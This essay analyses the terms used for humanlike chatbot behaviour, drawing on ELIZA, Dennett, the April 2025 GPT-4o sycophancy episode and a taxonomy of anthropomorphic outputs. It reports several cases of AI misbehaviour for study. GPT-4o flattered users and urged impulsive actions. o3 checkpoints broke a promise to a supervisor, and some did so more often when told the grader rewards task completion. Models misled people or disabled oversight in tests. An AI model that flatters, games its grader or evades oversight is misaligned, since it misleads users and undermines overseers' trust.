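# Deception, illusion and anthropomorphism: choosing words for designed behaviour in AI systems

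## Designed behaviour and the words used for it

A conversational system is software that people can converse with in ordinary language. Examples include support chatbots, general assistants such as ChatGPT, and companion apps, which offer a simulated friend or partner. Most now run on a large language model, a neural network trained on enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next. Much of the output of these systems reads as if it came from someone with feelings and opinions.

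A customer opens a support chat and sees three pulsing dots, which usually mean that a person is typing, although no one is. The customer reports a lost parcel and gets the reply "I'm sorry to hear that." A user returns to a companion app after a week away and finds the message "I missed you." A student pastes in two drafts of an essay, and the answer begins "I think the second one is stronger."

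Designed behaviour is behaviour that people scripted, prompted, trained for or knowingly kept in a system. The last category makes the definition much broader. If a developer notices in testing that a model apologises constantly and releases it anyway, the apologies are designed behaviour, because the developer chose to keep them.

Some writers call such behaviour deception, others illusion, and others anthropomorphism. Each word implies that a different party is acting.

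### The parties, and how the behaviour gets in

The developer builds the system, the deployer offers it to the public, and the user types the messages and reads the replies. An airline that puts another company's model on its website is only a deployer, while OpenAI is both developer and deployer because it builds and runs ChatGPT. Whether the system itself also counts as a party is disputed.

The simplest way to produce a humanlike reply is a script, a fixed rule that prints a particular line when the input matches a pattern. The typing dots in a chat window work in much the same way. A developer wrote interface code to draw them and may have added a delay so that the answer does not arrive too fast.

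A system prompt is a less direct way to design behaviour. It is text that the developer or deployer places before the conversation, usually out of the user's sight. It might include an instruction to answer as Mia, a warm and playful companion who is always glad to see the user. The model then generates replies that fit, so the instruction makes a line such as "I missed you" likely even though nobody wrote that line.

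Behaviour that comes from training is harder to trace. A language model first learns from text written by people, who apologise, hold opinions and miss each other, so it picks up a first-person manner. Human raters or automated graders then score its answers, and the developer adjusts the model to give high-scoring kinds of answer more often. If raters like sympathy, the model will produce more of it, even though no one chose any particular sympathetic sentence.

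### Three words and who acts in each

To deceive someone is, roughly, to cause them to believe something false, but philosophers disagree about what else is required. Intent-based definitions require the deceiver to do it on purpose, while effect-based definitions require only that the false belief be caused. Some researchers also speak of functional deception, in which a system systematically produces false beliefs that serve some outcome. This definition does not refer to mental states, so it can apply to software.

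An illusion is a misleading appearance. A straight stick looks bent in water, and nobody bent it or lied about it.

Anthropomorphism is an observer's attribution of human characteristics to something that is not human. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) treat it as mainly an act of interpretation by users, designers and institutions. They count an attribution as anthropomorphism whether or not the system's workings justify it. They distinguish anthropomorphism from anthropomorphic design, which is the deliberate introduction of humanlike cues such as names, voices, emotional language or the word "I". An anthropomorphic cue is any observable feature that invites the attribution.

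| Word | Who acts | "I missed you", so described |
|---|---|---|
| Deception (intent-based) | Developer or deployer | The company set out to make users believe that the app had missed them. |
| Deception (effect-based) | Whoever or whatever caused the false belief | The message misled users. |
| Deception (functional) | The system | The system produces false beliefs that keep users talking. |
| Illusion | No one | The message gives an illusion of longing. |
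| Anthropomorphism | The user or another observer | Users read longing into the message. |
| Anthropomorphic design | Developer or deployer | The company put emotional language into the app. |

*Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI* (2026) combines anthropomorphism and deception, treating humanlike design as itself a form of deception. A humanlike appearance, such as a robot's human face, "shows the false". A claim to agency or selfhood "hides the truth", and the paper's example is a chatbot that says "I think" while it performs statistical calculations. The paper grants that humanlikeness has benefits and asks designers only to consider whether a given use justifies the level of deception.

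That account is more secure for the typing dots than for "I think". The dots give a false impression whatever one believes about machine minds, because nobody is typing. "I think" is more contested, because to conclude that a system isn't thinking from the fact that it calculates, one also needs a view of what thinking is. "I missed you" falls somewhere between. A plain chatbot does no computing for a particular user between messages, so it wasn't missing anyone during that time, but the sentence also implies a feeling, and whether that part is false depends on whether the system can have feelings.

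### Agency, responsibility and experience

Describing the system as the one who acts treats it as an agent, and "agent" has more than one meaning. Functional agency is the capacity to pursue goals with some independence. Freire and colleagues use the phrase "agentic tool" for software that has this capacity while people still set its objectives and limits. Moral agency is the capacity to act for moral reasons and to bear responsibility for what one does. Consciousness differs from both and means having experiences, such as pain or pleasure.

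Pursuing a goal, being responsible for one's actions and having feelings do not always occur together. A newborn baby feels pain but is not responsible for anything. A chess program pursues checkmate, but no one holds it responsible for its actions or supposes that it enjoys winning. So a writer can report that a system pursued a goal without implying that it deserves blame or feels anything.

The surveys that Freire and colleagues cite found little support for the view that existing AI systems are conscious. In 2020, before ChatGPT was released, 82.42% of professional philosophers rejected or leaned against that view, and 3.39% accepted it or leaned towards it. A later survey of AI researchers found a median credence of 1% that AI systems with subjective experience existed in 2024, rising to 25% for 2034 and 70% for 2100. A description of designed behaviour that depends on machines never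 having experiences may therefore not stay accurate for long.

*Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI*, by contrast, treats agency as relational, meaning that it emerges from how a person interprets the machine's behaviour and how transparent that behaviour is. This is hard to reconcile with the same paper's view that a chatbot's claim to agency hides the truth, since the claim can only hide the truth if there is some fact about the system to hide. The functional sense of agency avoids this difficulty because a tester can check whether a program can pursue a goal over many steps.

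### The chess program that "wants" to protect its queen

People who know how a program works still say that it wants things. In *Intentional Systems* (1971), the philosopher Daniel Dennett gave the standard account of why this is reasonable. He described three strategies, which he called stances, that someone playing against a chess computer could use to predict its next move.

From the physical stance, the player would trace the machine's electrical state through to its output, which is possible in principle but hopeless in practice. From the design stance, the player would follow the program's instructions and assume that nothing breaks. This works for a typewriter, but the best chess computers of 1971 were too complex for even their designers to predict this way. That leaves the intentional stance, in which the player credits the computer with goals (checkmate, winning pieces), constraints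 (the rules) and information (where the pieces stand), then works out the most rational move and expects the computer to play it.

In Freire and colleagues' version of the example, the player says that the program "wants" to protect its queen or "believes" that a bishop is under threat. This wording is useful because it helps the player predict the program's move, but it doesn't settle what the program is. Dennett considers doubts about whether the computer really has beliefs irrelevant, since anyone who prefers to speak of its "information-store and goal-specifications" will make the same predictions. He adds that the strategy works whether or not the machine is conscious or a moral agent.

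The intentional stance relies on the design being close to optimal for its goals, so it can fail with a badly designed program, which will make moves that no rational player would. Dennett's player also chooses a stance to suit the task, taking the intentional stance when playing against the machine, the design stance when redesigning it and the physical stance when repairing it, and may switch between them without contradiction.

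A companion app can also be described in more than one way. A user may find that "it wants me to stay" predicts fairly well that the app will respond to every goodbye with a question. An engineer asked to change this behaviour needs a different description, perhaps that the developer trained the model on a score that rose with the length of conversations. Both descriptions can be true, but the first one's success at prediction does not support a conclusion about guilt or longing.

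### ELIZA, and who fooled whom

People have argued over these words for about as long as such software has existed. *ELIZA* (Weizenbaum, 1966) describes a program that let people at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology converse with a computer by typewriter. The program's best-known script imitated a Rogerian psychotherapist, who mostly turns the patient's statements back as questions.

The program scanned each sentence for keywords, took the one with the highest rank and tried the script's patterns for it. A matching pattern split the sentence into pieces, and a rule put some of them into a stock phrase. "It seems that you hate me" matches the pattern (0 YOU 0 ME), in which 0 stands for any number of words. The third piece is "hate", so the rule (WHAT MAKES YOU THINK I 3 YOU) yields "What makes you think I hate you". When the program found no keyword, it printed a remark that fits almost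 any input, such as "Please go on", or reused an earlier input.

Weizenbaum's program had a direct forerunner of the support chatbot's "I'm sorry to hear that". The script printed with his paper includes a rule that looks for "you are" (the program has already changed "I" to "you") with "sad", "unhappy", "depressed" or "sick" somewhere after it. The rule has four stock replies, the first of which is "I am sorry to hear you are" followed by the matched word. In the sample conversation, the typist mentions being depressed and gets this reply. Soon afterwards, the typist mentions being unhappy and gets the second.

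A program as simple as ELIZA could seem to understand its users because they supplied most of the meaning themselves. If a psychiatrist answers a remark about a long boat ride with "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that the psychiatrist has a purpose in asking, not that he has never heard of boats. Weizenbaum stressed that this assumption comes from the speaker, and so do the knowledge and insight that the speaker then credits to the other side.

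Weizenbaum reported that some people who used ELIZA were very hard to convince that it was not human, though he gave no numbers. The most famous user, his secretary, knew it was a program. She had watched him build it over many months, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World's First Chatbot*, but still insisted that he leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. Reactions like these led to the term "ELIZA effect", the tendency of users to read more understanding, empathy or intelligence into a program than its mechanisms justify. This evidence is thin, since it consists of an anecdote and a sentence in a technical paper. Shrager (2024), in *ELIZA Reinterpreted*, notes that Weizenbaum proposed experiments on how people interpret the program but never ran them.

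Weizenbaum wrote that anyone who writes a supposedly intelligent program is "clearly setting out to fool some observers for some time." He measured the programmer's success as the percentage of observers fooled multiplied by the time they take to catch on. The remark comes from "How to Make a Computer Appear Intelligent", a short article about a program that plays five-in-a-row. He published it in the trade magazine Datamation in February 1962, four years before ELIZA, when he worked for General Electric.

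That program scored each empty square by adding up fixed weights for the lines of five running through it: 5 for a line that already held one mark, 25 for two, 80 for three and 1,000 for four. It then favoured attack or defence depending on how its best square compared with its opponent's. Weizenbaum wrote that the resulting play kept up a "wonderful illusion of spontaneity", and admitted he had never beaten it.

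Just before the famous remark, Weizenbaum was drawing out a suggestion by Marvin Minsky, another AI researcher, that people find an activity intelligent as long as they can't see how it produces its results, and feel a little fooled once they can. Weizenbaum's claim that a program's author sets out to fool people therefore holds "by the above reasoning", that is, if Minsky is right. His tone is also mocking, as he goes on to award the highest IQs to programs so complex that their own authors have lost track of them. Taken literally, the reasoning implies that anyone who writes a good chess program and doesn't explain it would be a deceiver.

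The remark fits ELIZA only in part. Weizenbaum did write that one of the program's principal objectives so far had been "the concealment of its lack of understanding". But the same paper published the program's rules and announced the aim of stripping it of its magic, which suggests he did not mean to keep people fooled. Shrager goes further, with the hypothesis that ELIZA was never meant as a chatbot, but as a platform for studying how people interpret and misinterpret machines. The title of the 1966 paper and an outline of planned experiments found in Weizenbaum's archive support this. Shrager also argues that the illusion did not come from any abnormal error by users, since they were interpreting the program's lines as people interpret everything.

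Weizenbaum himself used all of these descriptions. In 1962 he wrote that the programmer fools the observer. In 1966 he wrote that the speaker supplies the understanding and, a few paragraphs later, that ELIZA "maintains the illusion of understanding".

### Blame and remedy

The choice of words affects who is blamed and what remedy follows. If the developer of the companion app deceived its users, the natural responses are to change the design and perhaps to compensate users or penalise the developer. If the system deceived them, engineers retrain, test or withdraw it, and the company can present itself as a fellow victim of its own product. If users anthropomorphised the system, the remedy is to teach them better, and part of the blame moves to the lonely person who believed the message. Calling the effect an illusion blames no one, which is fair if nobody meant to mislead but helps anyone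 who did to avoid responsibility.

Misidentifying the problem can also lead to a remedy that does not help. Notifying users that they are talking to a machine is a sensible way to correct the false belief that they are talking to a person. Weizenbaum's secretary did not have that belief, because she had watched him build the program, so she would have learned nothing new from such a notice.

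## Finding out who or what produced the behaviour

The choice between the words "deception", "illusion" and "anthropomorphism" depends on facts about the behaviour, so the first step is to describe the behaviour without them. A description that all the parties could accept needs six entries.

| Entry | What to write down |
|---|---|
| Words or cue | The exact sentence or interface feature, with the date, the product version and the messages that came before it |
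| Belief | What users came to believe, and the evidence that they believed it |
| Truth of the belief | False, true or undecided |
| Origin | How the behaviour got into the system |
| Knowledge | Who knew about the behaviour, and from what date |
| Gain | Who benefited from it, and how |

The chatbot's cue and the user's belief need separate evidence. In *Emotional Plausibility vs. Emotional Truth*, Bhat and Long (2025) audited six chatbots using the same ten prompts, including "I'm feeling lonely". Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, answered such messages with phrases like "I'm here for you" and "you matter". The audit documents the cues well, but Bhat and Long did not survey users, and they say it does not establish causal links between features and perception.

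Finding out what users believed requires asking them or reading what they wrote. One user quoted by Fortune (2026) wrote that other models merely say "I love you", whereas OpenAI's GPT-4o "made me feel it", and added, "He understood." This is good evidence about one person, but a warm description doesn't prove a false belief. Bhat and Long cite research in which middle school students called ChatGPT "understanding" while acknowledging that it was artificial.

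Whether a belief is false can depend on details of the software. Bhat and Long object to replies that appear phrase by phrase, because this suggests that the system is deliberating in real time when it has typically finished the whole reply almost at once. The impression is false if the reply was already finished. But a language model generates text piece by piece, and if the interface shows each piece as it arrives, the gradual display is accurate about the timing. "Undecided" suits a belief such as "it cares about me", whose truth depends on contested views about machine minds. Bhat and Long take a side when they call the systems "fundamentally unfeeling", but a neutral record should leave the question open.

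### Five origins and the evidence for each

The code is the best evidence that a behaviour is scripted, as with ELIZA, whose rules Weizenbaum published. Without the code, an outsider can look for wording that never varies, or for a cue that stays the same when the company changes the model behind the interface.

If the behaviour comes from a system prompt, the text of the prompt will usually show it. A sudden change in manner with no new model also suggests a prompt, but is weaker evidence. If a prompt reduces a habit, that doesn't show that an earlier prompt caused it, because a developer can also use a prompt to suppress a habit that came from training.

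When a developer rewarded a behaviour on purpose, the evidence is mostly internal: instructions to raters, the list of reward signals, and discussions of how the product should sound. Some of it becomes public. OpenAI wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* that it had designed ChatGPT's default personality to be "useful, supportive, and respectful". In the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) reported that a team called Model Behavior had over the years changed the chatbot's voice from that of a prudent robot to that of a warm friend.

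Training can also have unintended side effects. A developer can identify one by comparing the model before and after a change in training, or by retraining without the suspected cause. In *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI*, Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule (2026) distinguish systems that researchers built to deceive from models that misled people or disabled oversight in tests. They say that nobody had specified deception as an objective for the second group and that no reward signal encouraged it. The claim about reward signals is hard to verify because several of the models were commercial, such as OpenAI's o1, and outside testers could not inspect everything that their training had rewarded.

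Finally, the user may have asked for the behaviour. ChatGPT users can write custom instructions or choose a personality such as "friendly" or "quirky", and anyone can ask a chatbot to play a devoted partner. The evidence for this is the whole conversation, the user's settings and any stored memories, which a screenshot of one affectionate reply doesn't show.

A behaviour can have more than one origin. A user who picks "friendly" from a menu has requested the tone, but the company wrote the menu and decided what "friendly" would mean.

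### Degrees of design

The word "designed" covers very different degrees of control over behaviour. A scriptwriter chooses every word, someone writing a system prompt chooses only a character, and a developer who rewards warmth in training chooses only a tendency. An unnoticed side effect isn't designed, although the developer still caused it and may have been careless in not testing for it.

A side effect becomes designed behaviour when the developer knowingly decides to keep it, even if the software never changes. The record therefore needs to show who knew about the behaviour and when. A company that discovers a fault and leaves it in place for months has kept it, even if it never wanted the fault, unlike a company that removes the fault the day after discovering it.

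A developer who has heard only of a tester's vague unease also knows less about a behaviour than one who has a measured result, and a developer may prefer not to measure. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew an unintended behaviour in GPT-4o but kept a milder form of it.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that made it sycophantic, or excessively agreeable. When a user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model not only flattered users but also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

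In reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which scores steer the model, OpenAI combines several reward signals and decides how much weight to give each. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes meant to improve memory and bring in fresher data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they weakened the primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so the new signal probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy. OpenAI published no experiment showing how much each change contributed. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a simpler diagnosis from inside the company, that the training had put too much weight on exchanges that users liked.

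The update generally did well in OpenAI's offline evaluations, which run a model on prepared sets of prompts, and the small number of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. None of the tests used to decide on a launch measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's behaviour guidelines discouraged it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the users' response, and later described this as "the wrong call".

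The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April. OpenAI changed the system prompt late that night to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version of the model. The restoration took about 24 hours.

The accounts of who knew beforehand do not quite match. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, since some were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told the Times that the Model Behavior team had created a Slack channel to discuss the problem, which the article places before the release. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never reached the formal test results. If the employees are right, the sycophancy was more a risk that some staff had seen and the company accepted than an unnoticed side effect.

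OpenAI also stood to gain. Four employees said that users of the new version were more likely to return daily, and by then the return rate had become an important measure at the company. That doesn't prove that anyone at the company wanted flattery, because people also return to a chatbot when it is useful. OpenAI's spokesperson gave this reason for the company's interest in the figure.

OpenAI's next step is the clearest case of a developer learning of a behaviour and keeping it. The version it restored, from late March, was also sycophantic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, publicly admitted that recent updates had left ChatGPT "too sycophant-y", and the March version was one of them. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI did not go back further because it would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding.

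The flattery added in April was, at least by OpenAI's account, a side effect, and the company withdrew it within days. The flattery left over from March may have begun the same way, but from the end of April it was no longer an accident, because OpenAI knew about it and chose to keep serving the model that produced it. Writing that OpenAI wanted this flattery would still be unfair, since the company accepted it for the sake of something else.

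OpenAI was more deliberate about GPT-4o's warmth. After replacing the model with GPT-5 in August 2025, the company brought it back, partly because some paying users preferred its "conversational style and warmth". OpenAI wrote that this feedback "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The company had identified a humanlike trait, distinct from sycophancy, and kept it for its own sake.

### When training teaches a model to please its grader

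If the scores favoured flattery, one would expect the kind seen in April. Training may also teach a model more generally to produce whatever it has learned that its grader rewards. But a model that follows its grader behaves identically to one that follows its developers as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, separated the two by changing what models believed. "Belief" here means information that a model learned in training and that affects its behaviour. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, generated thousands of fictional memos, news articles and papers describing what the grader rewards and what another authority, such as OpenAI's leadership, prefers. They trained one copy of a model on documents in which the grader rewards one behaviour and the other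 authority prefers the opposite, and a second copy on documents with the two swapped. The difference in behaviour between the copies measures how far the model follows what the grader rewards rather than what the other authority prefers.

One study used several checkpoints (saved intermediate versions) from a single reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3. The run focused on capabilities and included no safety training. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor that it will not use a file-editing tool, but it cannot finish its coding task without that tool, so it must either break the promise or fail the task.

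| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the documents said the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke the promise when the documents said the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, reports that the late checkpoint's 87% rate of dishonesty was close to its rate before any documents, so the documents did not create the dishonesty. Learning that the grader rewards honesty changed the behaviour, even though the same documents described a leadership that wanted the task finished. A second test, in which the model faces bad consequences unless it falsifies regulatory reports, showed the same pattern.

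The researchers also used harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Across 14 coding tests, the preference for the grader over other authorities rose during training, while the gaps between pairs of other authorities changed comparatively little. This makes it less likely that the preference rose simply because later checkpoints had absorbed the documents better. The researchers separately checked gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public weights. A version that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on coding tests shifted towards the grader's preferred style by an average of 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

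This is good evidence that training can produce a tendency to satisfy the grader even when that conflicts with what the model has learned its developers want. It is weaker evidence about chatbots that flatter or console people. The trend comes from a single run, the tasks were mostly short programming problems, and Højmark and colleagues warn that the same model may behave differently in ordinary chat. One of the researchers was asked about sycophancy in the comments on the LessWrong post *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* and replied that the method could probably measure it, but that they had not explored such uses much.

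Even with this result, the developer is still part of the explanation for the behaviour, because people chose the grader and how long to train the model against it. Finding out whether the model intended to mislead the supervisor requires separate tests.

### What an outsider can establish

Most people who describe a chatbot's behaviour have no access to its training. A transcript gives them the exact words, and transcripts from repeated tests show how often the behaviour occurs. But the same sentence can come from any of the five origins, and a transcript rarely includes the system prompt. Asking the chatbot why it said something produces only more text. Højmark and colleagues point out that even the reasoning some models write out before answering often doesn't clearly match their final action.

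Companies publish specifications that describe how their models should behave, and these are evidence of a declared aim. OpenAI's specification discouraged sycophancy while GPT-4o was flattering its users. It therefore shows that the company knew of the danger, but it does not show what the company's reward signals favoured.

Release notes can be more useful for finding an origin. For example, OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record that GPT-5.3 Instant changed tone and conversational flow in response to user feedback. Such an entry shows that the change was deliberate, and an outsider can compare transcripts from before and after it. But the notes have gaps. OpenAI admitted that it did not proactively announce the April 2025 update and that its notes included too little about what had changed.

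Allegations in court records need to be separated from evidence. In October 2026 eight US states sued OpenAI. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reported that Iowa's complaint alleged that the chatbots pretend to be agreeable and compassionate while preying on the vulnerable. OpenAI responded that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving them. A complaint gives one side's version, and these eight add less than eight independent complaints would. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) found that the states had coordinated, used the same counsel and filed suits with large identical passages.

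Internal documents disclosed in a court case can show much more about who knew of a behaviour. Katz (2026), in *OpenAI's Head of ChatGPT Warned Publishers Faced an 'Existential Threat'*, described newly unsealed evidence that OpenAI and Microsoft employees privately warned that their products could replace journalism. Similar messages about a chatbot's manner could show that particular people knew of a behaviour on a particular date, but not that everyone at the company knew. The lawyers on each side also choose which messages to put before the court.

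## When anthropomorphism is the right word

"Anthropomorphism" is the right word for describing an observer's beliefs about a system. If someone reads a companion app's message and believes the app missed them, they have attributed a human feeling to software, and the word is accurate whatever the developer did. It does not describe how the message got into the app, who at the company knew about it or who profited from it.

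In *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference*, Phillips and de Visser (2026) distinguish humanlikeness from anthropomorphism in robots. They define humanlikeness as the degree to which a machine includes elements designed to mimic human characteristics or behaviour. Either can occur without the other, which gives four possible combinations. The examples here apply their scheme to software.

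| | Users attribute human characteristics | Users do not |
|---|---|---|
| **Developers designed humanlike cues** | Aligned anthropomorphism: a user takes the companion app's "I missed you" as affection | Humanlike design misalignment: a user finds "I missed you" silly and ignores it |
| **Developers did not** | Emergent anthropomorphism: a driver thinks the satnav is cross about a missed turning | Appropriate non-human interpretation: a user treats a search box as a search box |

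Teaching users is a sensible remedy for emergent anthropomorphism, because nobody designed a cue to prompt it. When the anthropomorphism is aligned, users are responding as the company intended. A chatbot's apology that came from training on human text could fall into either category, depending on whether the developer knew about the behaviour and kept it.

Phillips and de Visser also point out that a designer who attributes nothing human to a robot may still give it eyes to make people comfortable, expecting them to attribute human qualities to it. In that case, the designer has caused other people to anthropomorphise the robot but has not anthropomorphised it.

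### How the developer drops out of the sentence

Many writers use "anthropomorphism" for both a humanlike design and people's response to it. Phillips and de Visser say that research on how robots look rarely distinguishes carefully between the two. The anthropomorphism scale in the Godspeed questionnaire, a standard instrument in the field, has items about both the robot's humanlike appearance and what people attribute to it. A high score could therefore reflect the robot's design, the respondent's imagination or both.

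With chatbots, the confusion can change who seems responsible. *Anthropomorphism Is Breaking Our Ability to Judge AI* (Ball, 2026) opens by describing how companies make their models' text first-person, informal and conversational, and engineer synthetic voices to sound human. But the headline refers only to a habit of the audience, so someone who reads no further would conclude that users need to control themselves better. Using "humanlike design" instead of "anthropomorphism" would have pointed to the companies.

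*AI Mimicry and Human Dignity: Chatbot Use as a Violation of Self-Respect* (2026) is a philosophical article about people who treat chatbots as they would treat each other. Its subtitle places the violation in the user's conduct, even though chatbots, according to the abstract, "appear to be deliberately designed to elicit that response". If a company wrote a message to get an affectionate answer, an account that mentions only the person who answered is incomplete, though people may well owe themselves something in how they deal with machines. A fair description has to mention both that the company put emotional language into the app and that the user read longing into it.

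The user may not have done the attributing alone. Ferrario, Vinay and colleagues (2026), in *A Scoping Review of the Ethical Perspectives on Anthropomorphising*, observe that "attribution" can mean either the process of attributing or the belief that results. Most ethical writing concentrates on the belief. With a chatbot, that belief often develops over many exchanges, as the replies confirm and extend what the user has supposed.

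### Why people see a person in the machine

The most widely used psychological explanation comes from *On seeing human* (Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo, 2007), which proposes three causes for why people anthropomorphise in some situations and not in others.

People anthropomorphize partly because knowledge about humans comes to mind easily, a factor called "elicited agent knowledge". *Anthropomorphizing Technology*, a review of research relevant to children's use of voice assistants, describes how people use what they know about themselves and other humans to infer the hidden inner nature of something else. Humanlike features trigger this inference. According to Chicago Booth's *Are you looking at me*, giving an object eyes or a voice can be enough. A chatbot has fluent language, which until recently came only from people.

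People also want to understand and predict what is around them, a wish that psychologists call effectance motivation. When a machine behaves unpredictably, people can easily explain it by human motives, so a user whose chatbot refuses a request it granted yesterday may decide that it is in a bad mood. Dennett's chess player uses the same kind of explanation, but as a deliberate strategy.

The remaining cause is sociality motivation, the wish for company. *Anthropomorphism of Robots* explains that this wish leads people to look around them for social connections, and to invent them when necessary. On this account, a lonely person would be more likely than a contented one to believe a companion app's "I missed you".

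All three causes are facts about the user's mind, but a developer can act on each of them by giving a model a name and a voice, leaving its workings unexplained and advertising it to lonely people. The theory therefore gives less support for blaming users than it might seem to. It also helps to predict which designs will produce anthropomorphism, so a developer who knows the theory has little excuse for not expecting the result.

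In a 2025 meta-analysis, Stefanie Klein pooled the results of experiments on humanlike social cues in text-based chatbots. According to Ferrario and colleagues, she found that the cues had a "small positive effect" on users' social responses, which ranged from attitudes and feelings to rapport, trust and behaviour. The effect varied with the type of cue, the task and how structured the conversation was.

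Because the average effect is small, adding a name or a friendly greeting probably doesn't greatly change how most people see a chatbot. It could still affect a few users strongly, and they may be the ones at risk. We also can't infer much about false beliefs from Klein's result, because a person can like or trust a chatbot more without thinking that it has feelings.

Research known as "computers as social actors" found that people routinely apply social rules to computers they know are not human. They are polite to computers, for example, and some give their robot vacuum cleaners affectionate names. Freire and colleagues similarly argue that users who know a language model is a computational system may still respond as though it had a humanlike mind.

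However, *A systematic review and meta-analysis of psychological and behavioural responses* found notable differences between people's interactions with machines and with humans, both in prosocial and moral behaviour and in how people perceived their partners.

Social behaviour towards a machine does not prove that a person believes it has feelings. Someone who thanks a cash machine is probably following a habit, and would deny that the machine appreciates it. A writer who knows only that users say "please" to a chatbot can accurately report that they treat it politely, but needs further evidence to say that they believe it has feelings.

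### Sociomorphing as a rival description

Some researchers think that "anthropomorphism" misdescribes many of these responses, because being social is not especially human. They prefer "sociomorphing", which Freire and colleagues define as the perception of actual non-human social capacities. On this view, people can respond socially to something without imagining that it is like a person.

Playing fetch with a dog is a social exchange, but the person need not think that the dog has a human mind. Phillips and de Visser mention Sony's robot dog Aibo, which people often interpret as having animal characteristics and needing training, much like a pet.

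A chatbot has some capacities that make a social response reasonable. It takes turns, answers questions and changes its tone on request. A user who asks "could you make that shorter?" and expects a shorter version has perceived a real capacity, so "sociomorphing" describes the exchange better than "anthropomorphism".

The word suits "I missed you" less well. The app can send a greeting after a week's absence, but the greeting implies a feeling, and a user who believes in that feeling credits the app with more than the ability to send greetings. The user's expectations can help to distinguish the two beliefs. A user who expects the app to mention last week's conversation need only assume that it has stored something, whereas one who expects it to be hurt by a week of silence is attributing emotion to it.

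"Sociomorphing" also has a weakness, because it presupposes that the capacity is real. A company could use the word to present every warm response to its product as accurate perception of a social machine. A writer who uses it still has to establish that the product has the capacity.

### Sorting sentences by what they imply

"Humanlike" is too broad a word for criticising a particular output. *A Taxonomy of Linguistic Expressions That Contribute To Anthropomorphism of Language Technologies* (DeVrio, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) provides more specific terms. The researchers looked for chatbot outputs that someone had publicly described as humanlike or as harmful, adding ten sources at a time until new batches produced no new types of expression. They collected 395 outputs from 50 sources, mostly from 2022 to 2024. At least two researchers annotated each output, and the team grouped the 3,954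 annotations into 19 types of expression.

They also offer five "lenses" for spotting such expressions. A reader can look for suggestions of internal states, social position, material existence, autonomy and communication skill. One output can fall under several lenses and several types.

The taxonomy sorts outputs by what they imply, whether or not the implication is true. The outputs and types in the table below come from DeVrio and colleagues. The right-hand column, added here, lists what would have to be true for each output to be accurate.

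| Output | Type of expression | What would make it accurate |
|---|---|---|
| "I will remember this conversation in a few months" (Claude 3) | Anticipation, recall and change | The product keeps the conversation, or notes on it, for that long |
| "I used to be the same way", about buying cheaper incense (Bard) | Reciprocation | The system once bought cheaper incense |
| "I don't think Microsoft has made a mess of Bing" (Bing Chat) | Perspectives | The system has a view on the matter, not just a sentence about it |
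| "I'm sorry to hear that you're feeling sad" (a companion chatbot) | Emotions | If sincere, the system feels sympathy; if only polite, nothing about feelings |
| "Please just end this conversation" (Bing Chat) | Vulnerability | Continuing could harm the system or go against its wishes |
| "I'm just a language model!" (Gemini) | Self-comparison | The system is a language model |

Calling all of these outputs "anthropomorphic" hides the differences between them. The incense remark is false, because no language model has shopped for incense. Whether the promise to remember is true depends on the product's storage, which its developer can check. The plea to end the conversation raises the much harder question of whether software can have interests.

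"I missed you" combines at least three types of anthropomorphic language, since it expresses an emotion, claims a relationship and refers to time that has passed. An app with a record of the user's last visit could be right about the time but wrong about the emotion. Anyone who complains about the message should therefore specify which implication misled the user.

Developers often recommend or require disclaimers such as "I'm just a language model!" to prevent anthropomorphism. The statement is true, but DeVrio and colleagues argue that even a denial of humanness can encourage anthropomorphism, because a thing that describes its own limits seems capable of reflecting on itself. Similarly, hedges such as "I'm not quite sure" may discourage a user from relying on a wrong answer, but they also make the system seem a good judge of what it knows.

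A chatbot's most humanlike claims aren't necessarily its most misleading, because users may find them implausible. When one chatbot suggested going for brunch, the user asked how an AI could do that. Bing Chat's claim to have watched developers through their webcams is more believable, because a computer system could in principle have access to a webcam.

The taxonomy's main limit is that it catalogues humanlike cues rather than users' beliefs. The researchers deliberately marked anything that someone might find humanlike, and they did not measure how strongly each type of cue affects users. They also warn against trying to remove every humanlike trace from a chatbot's output. All language is human in origin, and a rule about which expressions sound "human" or "machine-like" could stigmatise people whose speech is labelled machine-like.

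### False beliefs without a deceiver

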